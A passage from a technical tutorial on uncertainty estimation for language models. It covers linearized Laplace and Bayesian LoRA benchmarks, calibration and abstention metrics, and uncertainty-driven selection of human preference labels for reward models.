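The ensemble scored poorly on Energy partly because its predictions were less accurate, with a typical error more than four times that of the other two methods. On Protein, linearized Laplace used a Kronecker-factored approximation of the curvature to save memory. NUQLS, which samples from the linearized network without that approximation, did about as well as the ensemble, although the ensemble's score varied considerably between runs.

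The results on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, were similar. A last-layer Laplace method with Kronecker factors had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting unfamiliar images, almost the same as the network without error bars (0.840). NUQLS scored 0.904 and the ensemble 0.876. In these tests, the approximations that developers add to save memory may have done more harm than linearization.

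## Measuring calibration and deciding when to abstain

Even when a linearized network closely approximates the original, its error bars can be poor predictors of when the model is wrong. To test them, an evaluator has to compare them with the model's mistakes on held-out questions.

### How to run the evaluation

1. Set aside labelled data and split them into a validation set and a test set. Use the validation set to choose everything adjustable, including the prior precision, the temperature and the threshold for declining. Keep the test set for the final measurement.
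2. Build another test set that differs from the training data in a known way, such as a new subject or a new format.
3. Fit a temperature to the same trained model, using the same validation set. Train a deep ensemble too if the budget allows.
4. For each method and both test sets, compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the negative log-likelihood and a risk-coverage curve, which the next subsection explains.
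5. Repeat with several random seeds, because the differences between methods are often small.

Temperature scaling is the essential comparison because it takes so little compute. A linearized method that can't outperform it isn't worth using. The ensemble gives an idea of how much better the estimates could be with more compute.

ECE needs a large test set. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 100 questions, its accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points through chance alone. A difference of a point or two in ECE between methods on a few hundred questions may therefore be due to chance. ECE also ignores the direction of the error. A model that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 10% whether it always states 90% confidence or always states 70%, but an operator who relies on those figures will accept too many answers in the first case and decline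 too many in the second.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the fraction of questions a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk at each level of coverage.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The operator declines the 200 most uncertain answers, of which 120 are wrong. Of the remaining 800 answers, 80 are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 20% to 10% at a coverage of 80%. Declining 200 answers at random would have removed only about 40 errors and left the error rate at 20%, while a perfect ranking by uncertainty would have removed all 200 errors.

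The operator has also declined 80 correct answers. If a person reviews every declined answer and never makes a mistake, the operator pays for 200 reviews to avoid 120 errors, or about 1.7 reviews per error. Declining answers further down the ranking usually takes more reviews per error avoided. If the next 50 answers contain only five errors, avoiding each one takes ten reviews, and the operator should decline them only if an error does at least as much damage as ten reviews cost.

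Verifying a strict error target takes many test answers. If none of 300 accepted test answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 1%, at 95% confidence. An operator who promises an error rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 accepted test answers with no mistakes, and those answers have to resemble the ones the system will give in use.

Curves are easiest to compare when the methods rate the same answers. An ensemble gives somewhat different answers from a single network, so its curve may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its uncertainty estimates are no better.

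### Why temperature scaling can't improve the ranking of two-answer questions

With two possible answers, the model's confidence depends only on the margin between their logits. Margins of 4 and 2 give confidences of 98% and 88%. A temperature of 2 halves both margins and lowers the confidences to 88% and 73%. This may fully correct the calibration, but confidence is still lower for the answer with the smaller margin. The 200 most uncertain answers out of 1,000 are the same at any temperature, so changing the temperature changes the stated confidence at each point on the risk-coverage curve but not the curve itself.

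Linearized error bars can change how answers rank by confidence because they differ between inputs. If a margin of 4 has a standard deviation of 5 and a margin of 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging over the Gaussians gives confidences of about 77% and 87%. The model would then abstain first on the answer with the larger margin. This reranking is the main reason to expect linearized estimates to help with abstention, but the benefit depends on the standard deviations being larger where the model is more often wrong. If they were the same for every input, the ranking would be the same as with temperature scaling.

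When questions have more than two possible answers, temperature can change how they rank by confidence. Suppose two questions have four options each. In the first, the top answer's logit is 1 higher than that of one other option, and the remaining two have almost no probability, so the confidence is 73%. In the second, the top answer's logit is 2.2 higher than that of each other option, so the confidence is 75%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these confidences to 62% and 50%, which reverses the ranking.

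### Laplace-LoRA and a rival on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on questions with a fixed set of answers. Winogrande contains sentences with a blank and two options for filling it, ARC and OpenBookQA contain multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Laplace-LoRA on these tasks next to those for its own method, which doesn't linearize the network.

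Bayesian-LoRA learns a probability distribution over the adapter matrices during fine-tuning. In these tests, a 9 by 9 matrix of random variables controls each adapter matrix, which keeps the number of extra weights small. It predicts by sampling several versions of the adapters and averaging their predicted probabilities. Training took 1.23 times as long as with ordinary LoRA. Prediction took 2.8 times as long with four samples, compared with 4.4 times for Laplace-LoRA.

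The table gives the ECE in percent, followed by the negative log-likelihood. S and M denote the small and medium Winogrande training sets.

| Dataset | LoRA alone | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-S | 30.8 / 2.75 | 12.8 / 0.68 | 7.8 / 0.66 | 4.9 / 0.79 |
| Winogrande-M | 24.9 / 2.43 | 6.3 / 0.58 | 4.8 / 0.55 | 3.0 / 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 / 1.64 | 4.6 / 0.90 | 7.5 / 0.86 | 9.2 / 0.77 |
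| ARC-Easy | 8.9 / 0.54 | 4.7 / 0.43 | 3.4 / 0.41 | 5.3 / 0.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 / 0.71 | 7.2 / 0.67 | 3.5 / 0.62 | 5.7 / 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 / 0.43 | 2.5 / 0.35 | 1.9 / 0.34 | 2.1 / 0.29 |

Laplace-LoRA had a lower negative log-likelihood than temperature scaling on all six datasets and a lower ECE on five. But temperature scaling achieved most of the same improvement over ordinary LoRA. On Winogrande-S, it cut the negative log-likelihood from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA cut it to 0.66. The model was right 67% of the time on this dataset, so giving every answer a confidence of 67% would have scored about 0.63, better than either method.

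Neither Laplace-LoRA nor Bayesian-LoRA is clearly better. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on four datasets, and Bayesian-LoRA had the better log-likelihood on four. On the two Winogrande sets, Bayesian-LoRA had the better ECE but the worse log-likelihood. A few very confident mistakes by Bayesian-LoRA could explain this, since such mistakes worsen log-likelihood much more than ECE. Abstaining when confidence is low would not catch them.

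Lin and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA on questions from other datasets. On the two ARC sets, which are similar to OpenBookQA, Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 5.5% and 3.1%, compared with 9.4% and 6.3% for temperature scaling. On computer science, engineering, law and health questions, its ECE rose to between 12.8% and 23.9%, and temperature scaling was slightly better on law and health. Bayesian-LoRA did better than Laplace-LoRA on three of these four subjects.

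Lin and colleagues say this happens because methods applied after training learn a fixed rescaling, which no longer fits when the questions change. That describes temperature scaling well but Laplace-LoRA less so, because Laplace-LoRA's error bars depend on each input's Jacobian and can widen for unfamiliar questions. They apparently didn't widen enough on law questions, since the model was right only 37% of the time and had an ECE of 24%.

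### A tougher benchmark

In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues argued that most of these datasets are poor tests of uncertainty methods because newer language models can already answer the questions before fine-tuning. An 8-billion-weight model from the Qwen3 family got 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions right before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. If fine-tuning teaches the model almost nothing, uncertainty about what it learned from the fine-tuning data can't matter much, and a Bayesian method uses a lot of compute just to recalibrate existing knowledge.

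Bayesian Adaptation Gym adds tasks on which the model has more to learn from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 39% to 84% on working out the output of a logic circuit, and from 67% to 97% on matching a plotted curve to one of four formulas. The benchmark also keeps Winogrande, where fine-tuning on 640 examples raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but the log-likelihood score worsened from 1.66 to 2.61 because the fine-tuned model was very confident in its wrong answers.

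Samplawski and colleagues tested text models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and image-and-text models with 2 to 8 billion, using four random seeds. The next table gives the ECE on ARC-Easy in percent. BLoB, another alternative to Laplace-LoRA, learns a separate mean and variance for each weight in one of the two adapter matrices during fine-tuning.

| Model size | LoRA alone | Temperature scaling | Deep ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
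|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 8.4 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 3.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 31.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 billion | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 35.1 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 40.8 | 0.9 |

Every method except Laplace-LoRA became better calibrated as the models grew. Laplace-LoRA became far worse, and nearly all of its calibration error on the largest model must be underconfidence. With Laplace-LoRA, that model answered 97.2% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 2.8 points of the 40.8-point error. Its average stated confidence must have been between 56% and 62%.

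An operator who used these confidences uncorrected would abstain far too often. Suppose an error is five times as bad as a review, so the operator should send an answer for review whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%. The average stated chance of error is about 40%, so most answers would go to review, although fewer than 3% are wrong. The estimates may still rank answers well by their risk of error, in which case rescaling on validation data could make them usable.

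A badly chosen prior precision is one possible cause. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, which its developers had written for older models. When there are more than two options, error bars that are much too wide can also change the model's answers. The 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 87.9% with Laplace-LoRA and 91.2% without it.

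Laplace-LoRA did better on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. With the 8-billion-weight model, it had an ECE of 6.9%, compared with 9.7% for temperature scaling and 17.1% for BLoB. Samplawski and colleagues call Laplace-LoRA's performance inconsistent across datasets. They advise anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

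### More training data

Winogrande has training sets of several sizes and a single test set, so we can use it to see how the value of each method depends on the amount of training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood for the 8-billion-weight model. The last column gives the score from assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the ordinary LoRA model's accuracy. This requires no uncertainty method but provides no way to choose which answers to decline.

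| Training examples | LoRA alone | Temperature scaling | Deep ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 2.54 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 640 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 1.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 2,558 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 10,234 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods help most when training data are scarce and that all the methods converge as the data grow. The first claim holds when the comparison is with ordinary LoRA. Temperature scaling did at least as well as the Bayesian methods with 160 and 640 training examples, but it had the unfair advantage of access to a Winogrande validation set of 30,164 labelled questions. Anyone with that many labels would use most of them for training. Fitting a single temperature takes far fewer labels, but the experiment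 doesn't show how well it works with, say, 50.

With the two smallest training sets, none of the methods did better than giving every answer the same confidence. Their confidences may still have ranked the answers usefully, since spreading confidences too widely or too narrowly also raises the negative log-likelihood. With the largest training set, Laplace-LoRA had the best score of all nine methods in the benchmark, and it also did so for three of the other four model sizes. With that much training data, its advantage over ordinary LoRA had become small.

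Temperature scaling made the score slightly worse with 10,234 examples. This should rarely happen if the validation and test questions are alike, because the temperature could have been left at 1, which doesn't change the predictions. The two sets of questions probably differ somewhat. To avoid this problem, validation data should come from the same source as the cases the system will face.

### Questions and images unlike the training data

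Samplawski and colleagues also fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA and tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. With the 8-billion-weight model, Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on three of the five subjects. On physics, for example, ECE was 12.1% with Laplace-LoRA, 16.9% with temperature scaling and 31.0% with ordinary LoRA. But temperature scaling had a better log-likelihood on all five subjects with both the 8-billion-weight and the 14-billion-weight models.

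Underconfidence on familiar questions can make a method look good under such a shift. If a model always states 75% confidence and is right on 92% of familiar questions and 70% of physics questions, its ECE falls from 17% on the familiar questions to 5% on physics, even though its confidence is the same on both. An evaluator should therefore check whether confidence falls on the shifted set.

The logic circuits provide a cleaner test, because researchers can write the same problem as a diagram or as a formula. The smallest model did well on formulas after training on diagrams, but its accuracy fell from 85% to 63% when trained on formulas and tested on diagrams. The ECE of the temperature-scaled model rose from 3.0% to 12.3%, nearly the same as the unscaled model's. Laplace-LoRA was no better, at 13.1%, while BLoB's ECE rose only to 7.9%.

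One experiment tested the methods on yes-or-no questions about radiology images, with increasing amounts of random noise added to the pixels. Accuracy fell for every method. The experiment also measured the entropy of the wrong predictions at the highest noise level. Entropy is highest when the model gives both answers a probability of 50%. Ordinary LoRA stayed confident in its mistakes, while Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, two other Bayesian methods and the temperature-scaled model were much less confident in theirs.

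That result limits what we can learn about abstention from the test. Temperature scaling can't change how yes-or-no answers rank by confidence, so it raised the entropy of wrong answers only by raising the entropy of right ones too. To show that a Bayesian method helps with abstention, one would have to compare the entropy of wrong answers with that of right ones, or plot the risk-coverage curve.

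### Choosing what to learn from

The benchmark also includes active learning, in which the model's uncertainty is used to choose which examples to label. This experiment tested an image-and-text model with 8 billion weights on matching curves to formulas. It began with ten random labelled examples. In each round, the adapters were trained from scratch, 1,000 random unlabelled examples were scored, and the ten with the highest scores were labelled and added to the training set.

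For Bayesian methods, the score was the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one sample of the weights gives an answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, and the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both give 50%, the score is zero because the predictions are identical. For ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling, which have no samples to compare, the score was the entropy of the prediction.

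All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log-likelihood than the other methods. The best was ScalaBL, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier. The researchers suspect Laplace-LoRA did badly because its curvature estimates are poor with so few training examples. Each method both chose its examples and made the final predictions, so a better score could reflect better calibration as much as better choices of examples.

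Laplace-LoRA also needed much more memory for prediction than any other method. The sampling methods run the network ten times but can do so one run at a time, so they take longer than ordinary LoRA but need no more memory. Laplace-LoRA doesn't sample the network, but it was still slower than a single run because it has to compute Jacobians for each input.

### How uncertainty shrinks with data

As an operator collects more labels, the rate at which uncertainty falls determines how soon the system can answer more questions itself. Rosso and colleagues measured this rate for several methods, including dropout sampling, deep ensembles and posterior sampling. In most of their experiments, average epistemic uncertainty followed a power law, N^γ, where N is the number of training examples and γ is negative. Halving the uncertainty takes twice as much data if γ is −1 and 32 times as much if γ is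 −0.2.

γ varied with the network, the method and the training settings, so developers have to measure it for their own models. In one test on a toy problem, a curve fitted to small training sets predicted uncertainty well for sets of up to a million examples. In another test, which combined dropout sampling with a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty rose as data were added.

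Linearized Laplace came closest to classical theory. The researchers applied it with the full curvature matrix to a small network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, using 5 to 500 training examples. With little data, the uncertainty depended on the prior precision, which they varied from 0.001 to 1. As the data grew, the uncertainty approached the 1/N rate for every prior precision, because the curvature from the data grew in proportion to N and eventually outweighed any fixed prior.

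The pattern disappeared when they fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, and applied the Laplace approximation to its LoRA weights. The uncertainty stayed flat regardless of how much fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that pretraining on a huge amount of text had already reduced the uncertainty as far as possible.

Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned model may have been so confident that more data barely changed the curvature, leaving the error bars to come mostly from the prior. Each two-answer training example adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 when the model gives an answer a probability of 99.9%. A thousand such examples add about as much curvature as four on which the model is undecided. Varying the prior precision would distinguish the two explanations, because error bars that come mostly from the prior would change with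 it.

These experiments track the size of the uncertainty estimates but not their accuracy. An error bar can shrink at a steady rate and still be too small throughout, so an operator still needs a test set to find out whether the errors shrink too.

### Free-form answers

Language models mostly write their answers instead of choosing from a list, which makes uncertainty harder to define. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, the words or word fragments it writes one at a time. But the operator wants to know whether the answer is right, and many strings of tokens can express the same answer.

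Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One model is equally likely to write "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" or "That would be Canberra". The entropy over these strings is 2 bits, even though they all give the same answer. Another model is equally likely to write "Canberra" or "Sydney". Its entropy is only 1 bit, but it is wrong half the time. A system that declined to answer when this entropy was high would reject the first model's correct answers before the second model's unreliable ones. Length causes a similar problem, because a 200-token answer in which each token has a probability of 99% has a total probability of only 13%.

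One remedy is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. This semantic entropy is 0 bits for the model that always answers Canberra and 1 bit for the other. But it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty either. A model asked to name a prime number below ten might choose equally among 2, 3, 5 and 7. Its semantic entropy would be 2 bits even though every answer is right.

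Linearized error bars apply to logits, so for written text they describe uncertainty about the next token. *Bayesian-LoRA* tests this kind of uncertainty on models that write out solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. For a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the negative log-likelihood of the written reasoning (lower is better) was 2.17 with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.96 with temperature scaling, 0.81 with a Laplace approximation and 0.51 with Bayesian-LoRA. But these scores don't measure whether the final answer is right, and accuracy was 49.8% both with and without the Laplace approximation.

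A developer can avoid the problem by training a separate output head to answer a yes-or-no question, which is whether a finished free-form answer is correct. The head reads the original question and the answer, and it is trained on answers that people or an automatic checker have marked right or wrong. Because it has a single logit, the linearized variance applies directly, and an unfamiliar kind of question can lower the confidence even if the predicted logit is high. Like a reward model, though, the head will learn to overlook the same mistakes as its checkers.

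### Evidence on abstention itself

The two benchmarks measure calibration much more thoroughly than abstention. Lin and colleagues argue that a better-calibrated model is more likely to skip questions it would get wrong, which improves the trade-off between risk and coverage. The two-answer case shows that better calibration doesn't guarantee this improvement, but it does help an operator choose a sensible threshold.

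Tests of whether the uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones provide more direct evidence. In one such test, the GPT-2 experiment on film reviews, linearized estimates had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. A system that abstained when these estimates were highest could remove errors much faster than one that abstained at random. However, the estimates should be compared with the model's ordinary confidence, which requires no extra computation.

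Comparisons with other sources of confidence are also incomplete. Both benchmarks compare Laplace-LoRA with methods that sample the network's weights, and the results vary by dataset and model. Samplawski and colleagues note that the most popular approaches for large models use only the output, either sampling several answers and checking whether they agree or asking the model to state its confidence. Neither their benchmark nor *Bayesian-LoRA* includes these approaches, so neither can show whether linearized estimates would rank free-form answers better than these approaches do.

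A developer can run the missing comparison on a modest budget. The test needs a few thousand free-form answers graded for correctness, with four scores for each: the ordinary confidence, the model's stated confidence, the agreement between sampled answers, and the confidence from a linearized correctness head. Because all four scores rate the same answers, any difference between the risk-coverage curves comes from how the scores rank them. Leaving one subject out of the head's training data and plotting that subject's curve separately would show whether the linearized error bars help on unfamiliar subjects, where they should help most.

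## Choosing which comparisons humans should label

Abstaining protects users from a model's doubtful answers but doesn't improve the model. Improving it takes new labels, and in active learning, developers use the model's error bars to help decide which labels to collect.

### The selection rule

A developer with a reward model and a pool of unlabelled pairs of responses can choose a batch as follows:

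1. For each pair, compute Δ, the difference between the features of the two responses. For a network linearized in more than its last layer, use the difference between their Jacobians.
2. Compute ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, the variance of the reward margin, where H is the total curvature from the labels so far.
3. Pick the pair with the largest variance.
4. Add ΔΔᵀ to H, remove the pair from the pool, and return to step 2 until the batch is full.
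5. Ask people to label the batch, then retrain the reward model.

The square root of ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ is a kind of length that gives less weight to directions on which the model already has plenty of data. In the reward-head example, H has 100, 4 and 1 on its diagonal if every comparison counts fully, and each new label adds 1 to the entry for its feature. A first label on feature 3 has the largest effect, reducing that feature's standard deviation from 1 to 0.707. One more label on feature 2, the rare feature, reduces its standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.447, while one more on feature 1, the common feature, only reduces it from 0.1 to 0.0995.

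If every pair in the pool differs by one unit in a single feature, the rule uses its first three labels on pairs that differ in feature 3. It then splits the next 192 labels equally between features 2 and 3 before it picks any pair that differs in feature 1.

Step 4 doesn't need the label, because this version of H depends only on the features, not on which response people preferred. The developer can therefore choose a whole batch before anyone labels anything. The step also helps keep near-duplicates out of the batch. If the pool holds 50 near-copies of a pair with variance 1, picking one halves the variance of the rest, and other pairs then rank above them.

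The exact Hessian also weights each comparison by p(1 − p). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a comparison is most informative when the features differ a lot and the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose one pair has a margin variance of 1 and a predicted margin of 3, while another has a variance of 0.25 and a predicted margin of 0. The unweighted rule picks the first pair because its variance is higher. Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives scores of 0.045 and 0.0625, so the weighted rule picks the second. Liu and colleagues caution that these rules often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are for deep networks.

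### Optimal design and linear bandits

Long before language models, statisticians faced the same problem when choosing which experiments to run on a limited budget. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of H, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. In the example, the determinant is 100 × 4 × 1 = 400. One more label on feature 1 raises it to 404, compared with 500 for feature 2 and 800 for feature 3. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, so the pair with the largest variance is also the best single step towards a D-optimal design. A G-optimal design instead minimizes the largest variance of any pair in the pool.

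The rule also appears in the theory of linear bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are a linear function of known features and receives a result only for the option it chose. The central tool is a confidence bound under which, with high probability, the error in every predicted margin is at most a multiplier times √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ). Labelling the pair with the largest value of this square root therefore reduces the worst error the bound allows.

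*Active Preference Optimization* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to language models. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) describe the 2024 method as choosing the pair with the widest confidence interval, using the curvature with the p(1 − p) weights. The 2024 paper's theory limits how much worse the response chosen by the learned reward can be than the best response, on the worst prompt. According to Zhao and Jun, such limits typically shrink in proportion to d/√T, where d is the number of features and T the number of labels. Ignoring constants, a reward head with 4,096 features would need about 17 million labels to bring d/√T down to 1. The theory therefore supports choosing pairs this way, but developers can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

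Active selection also creates a problem for the bounds, because the one Zhao and Jun use requires that earlier labels not influence the choice of later pairs. To meet this requirement, their algorithm with a full guarantee has people label all the chosen pairs a second time, then fits the final reward model to only the new labels. The unweighted rule avoids this problem if the features stay fixed, because it would choose the same pairs whatever people answered. It loses this advantage once retraining changes the features.

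### When a wide error bar isn't worth narrowing

Zhao and Jun object to choosing pairs by interval width alone. Suppose one pair has a predicted margin of 3, with bounds of 1 and 5. The interval is wide, but both bounds favour the same response. Another pair has a predicted margin of 0.1, with bounds of −0.4 and 0.6. Its interval is only a quarter as wide, but it includes zero, so it is unclear which response people prefer. Zhao and Jun propose to score each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of its predicted margin. The scores are −1 and 0.4, so the second pair goes to the labellers.

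They prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than choosing by width. In their example, d pairs share no features, and one pair has a small true margin ε while the rest have a margin of 1. Choosing by width takes on the order of d/ε² labels to determine every sign, because it labels all the pairs about equally often. Their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

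But getting every sign right may be the wrong goal. With a margin of 0.1, people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, so a language model that produces the other one loses very little. A developer who wants to discount doubtful rewards may care more about whether a margin is 1 or 5 than about the sign of a near-tie.

Their rule also needs error bars of the right width, which the simpler rule doesn't. If all the standard deviations in the example double, the half-widths become 4 and 1. The scores become 1 and 0.9, so the rule now picks the pair whose order was already clear.

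A different weakness of both rules is that they ignore how often a kind of comparison comes up. A pair of garbled responses may have very unusual gradients, yet a label for it teaches the model nothing that users will need. A developer can correct for this by estimating how much each label would help on typical pairs. Labelling a pair x reduces the variance at another pair x′ by

c(x′, x)² / (1 + c(x, x))

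where c is the covariance of the two margins. In the example, a label on feature 3 lowers the variance of feature-3 pairs by 0.5, and a label on feature 2 lowers the variance of feature-2 pairs by 0.05. If 1% of the comparisons that matter involve feature 3 and 50% involve feature 2, the average reductions are 0.005 and 0.025. The label on feature 2 is then five times as valuable, although the basic rule would choose feature 3.

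### ActiveDPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the language model as its own reward model, with the implicit reward

r(x, y) = b log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to response y given prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability it assigned before preference training, and b is a constant. The full formula also has a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The gradient of this reward is b times the gradient of the response's log-probability, so the selection rule can use the language model's own gradients.

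*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. In each round of its experiments, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The selection rule picks 50 of these pairs, a labeller compares the responses in each, and DPO trains the model on the results. The next round uses new responses and gradients from the updated model.

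The theoretical support is a bound on the error in the reward difference. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, for all prompts and pairs of responses,

|estimated difference − true difference| ≤ ν √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) + ε

where φ is the scaled difference between the two gradients. V is the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled pairs plus a multiple of the identity matrix, so it plays the same role as H. The multiplier ν comes from earlier work on bandits with neural networks, and ε covers the error from treating the network as linear.

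The proof makes several assumptions:

- The reward model is a fully connected network, and its width exceeds a threshold that grows with its depth, the number of rounds and the number of labels in each round.
- The true reward always lies between −1 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.
- The neural tangent kernel's matrix over the inputs has no eigenvalues at or near zero.

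A small ε requires a very wide network. Apart from a logarithmic factor, ε shrinks as the width to the power −1/6, so halving ε requires a network 64 times as wide. ε also grows with the number of rounds.

Lin and colleagues argue that the bound should also hold for language models, which are transformers rather than fully connected networks, because it needs only two facts about wide networks. The first is that the kernel stays constant during training, which other researchers have established for transformers of infinite width. The second is that the trained network's predictions approach those of the matching Gaussian process. Nobody has proved this for transformers in general, and Lin and colleagues rely on experiments by Malladi and colleagues, which had mixed results.

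A better defence of the method is that it computes its gradients at the current weights, so it doesn't need the kernel to stay constant. This doesn't bound the error, but choosing which comparisons to label doesn't require a bound.

Three changes make the rule practical. It uses gradients only for rank-128 LoRA weights, compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, and updates V after each choice within a batch. With this projection, V has 67 million entries. Smaller projections gave worse results, and larger ones gave no further improvement. Once the labelled pairs span all 8,192 dimensions, projection can hide unfamiliar directions, but at 50 labels a round that would take more than 160 rounds.

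Lin and colleagues also rescale every gradient to length 1. To justify this, they first say that longer responses have smaller gradients, which would otherwise make the rule favour short ones, but later say that longer responses have larger gradients. The later statement fits DPO better, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Rescaling consistently improved results on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, and made little difference on TLDR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. It departs from the theory, in which the length of a gradient is part of the uncertainty. When both gradients in a pair have length 1, the squared length of their difference is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so with few labels the rule mostly picks pairs of responses that would push the weights in different directions.

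The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on both datasets. Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO led to higher average rewards than random selection, Active Preference Optimization and a heuristic based on entropy and reward margins. They plot the gains but don't tabulate them. In one setting, all the methods performed about equally after the last round. ActiveDPO's advantage in win rates against the initial model appeared mainly in the last few rounds. The comparison with Active Preference Optimization is also uneven, because that method kept its original responses while ActiveDPO got new ones from the improved model.

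In these experiments, a reward model trained on human comparisons, instead of people, supplied the labels, and it also scored the final responses. The gains therefore show that ActiveDPO learned this reward model's preferences from fewer labels, but the experiments did not test whether people would prefer its responses.

Another experiment supports using the language model's own gradients. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data and then trained each on three sets of comparisons. One of the sets gave one copy its best win rate and the other copy its worst, but a rule that ignores the model being trained would choose the same comparisons for both.

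### Laplace approximations and Kalman filters

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used an estimate that requires much less compute. They applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a reward model based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The layer has about 512 weights, so they could compute its exact Hessian.

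For each prompt, the method draws one set of last-layer weights from the Gaussian and picks the response that scores highest with those weights. It then picks a second response to compare with the first. This can be the response whose probability of beating the first has the highest variance, a response with a high predicted score, or one chosen by a mix of the two criteria. Another reward model labelled the comparisons in place of humans. The table shows how often the trained reward model agreed with the held-out preferences.

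| How the pair was chosen | 1,400 labels | 3,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Rival with the highest variance | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Rival with a high score | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every version did better than choosing pairs at random, but uncertainty may not be the reason. With 3,500 labels, the version that chose rival responses by score did best, and the version that selected for high variance gained least. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploring uncertain pairs helps less once the model has learned enough. Comparing good responses with each other may also have helped, regardless of the error bars. Running the same method with the error bars set to zero would test this.

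The figures for 3,500 labels come from a single run with 1,000 test comparisons, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from chance alone. The method retrained the last two layers, about 6 million weights, but its error bars covered only the output layer. Laplace-LoRA also did poorly in Bayesian Adaptation Gym's active-learning test, which is another reason to be cautious about Laplace estimates from few labels.

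*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method that updates a reward model without retraining it. PreferenceEKF tracks the model's weights with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter stores a Gaussian over the weights. When a label arrives, it linearizes the predicted preference at the current weights and uses a formula to update the Gaussian's mean and covariance. For the next label, it linearizes again at the new weights.

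The method restricts changes in the weights to a 200-dimensional space, so the covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries. Zhou and Biyik find this space by training briefly on a small set of labels and extracting the main directions in which the weights moved. Random directions also work if there are enough of them.

The filter uses each label once, so it can't correct earlier linearizations. In the one-weight network f = (wx)², the derivative at x = 1 is 2 when w = 1 and 6 when w = 3. With squared error and unit noise, a label processed at w = 1 adds 4 to the curvature. That contribution stays at 4 even if w later moves to 3, where the same label would add 36. The method also ignores uncertainty outside its 200 directions, so it gives no error bar for the margin between two responses that differ only outside those directions.

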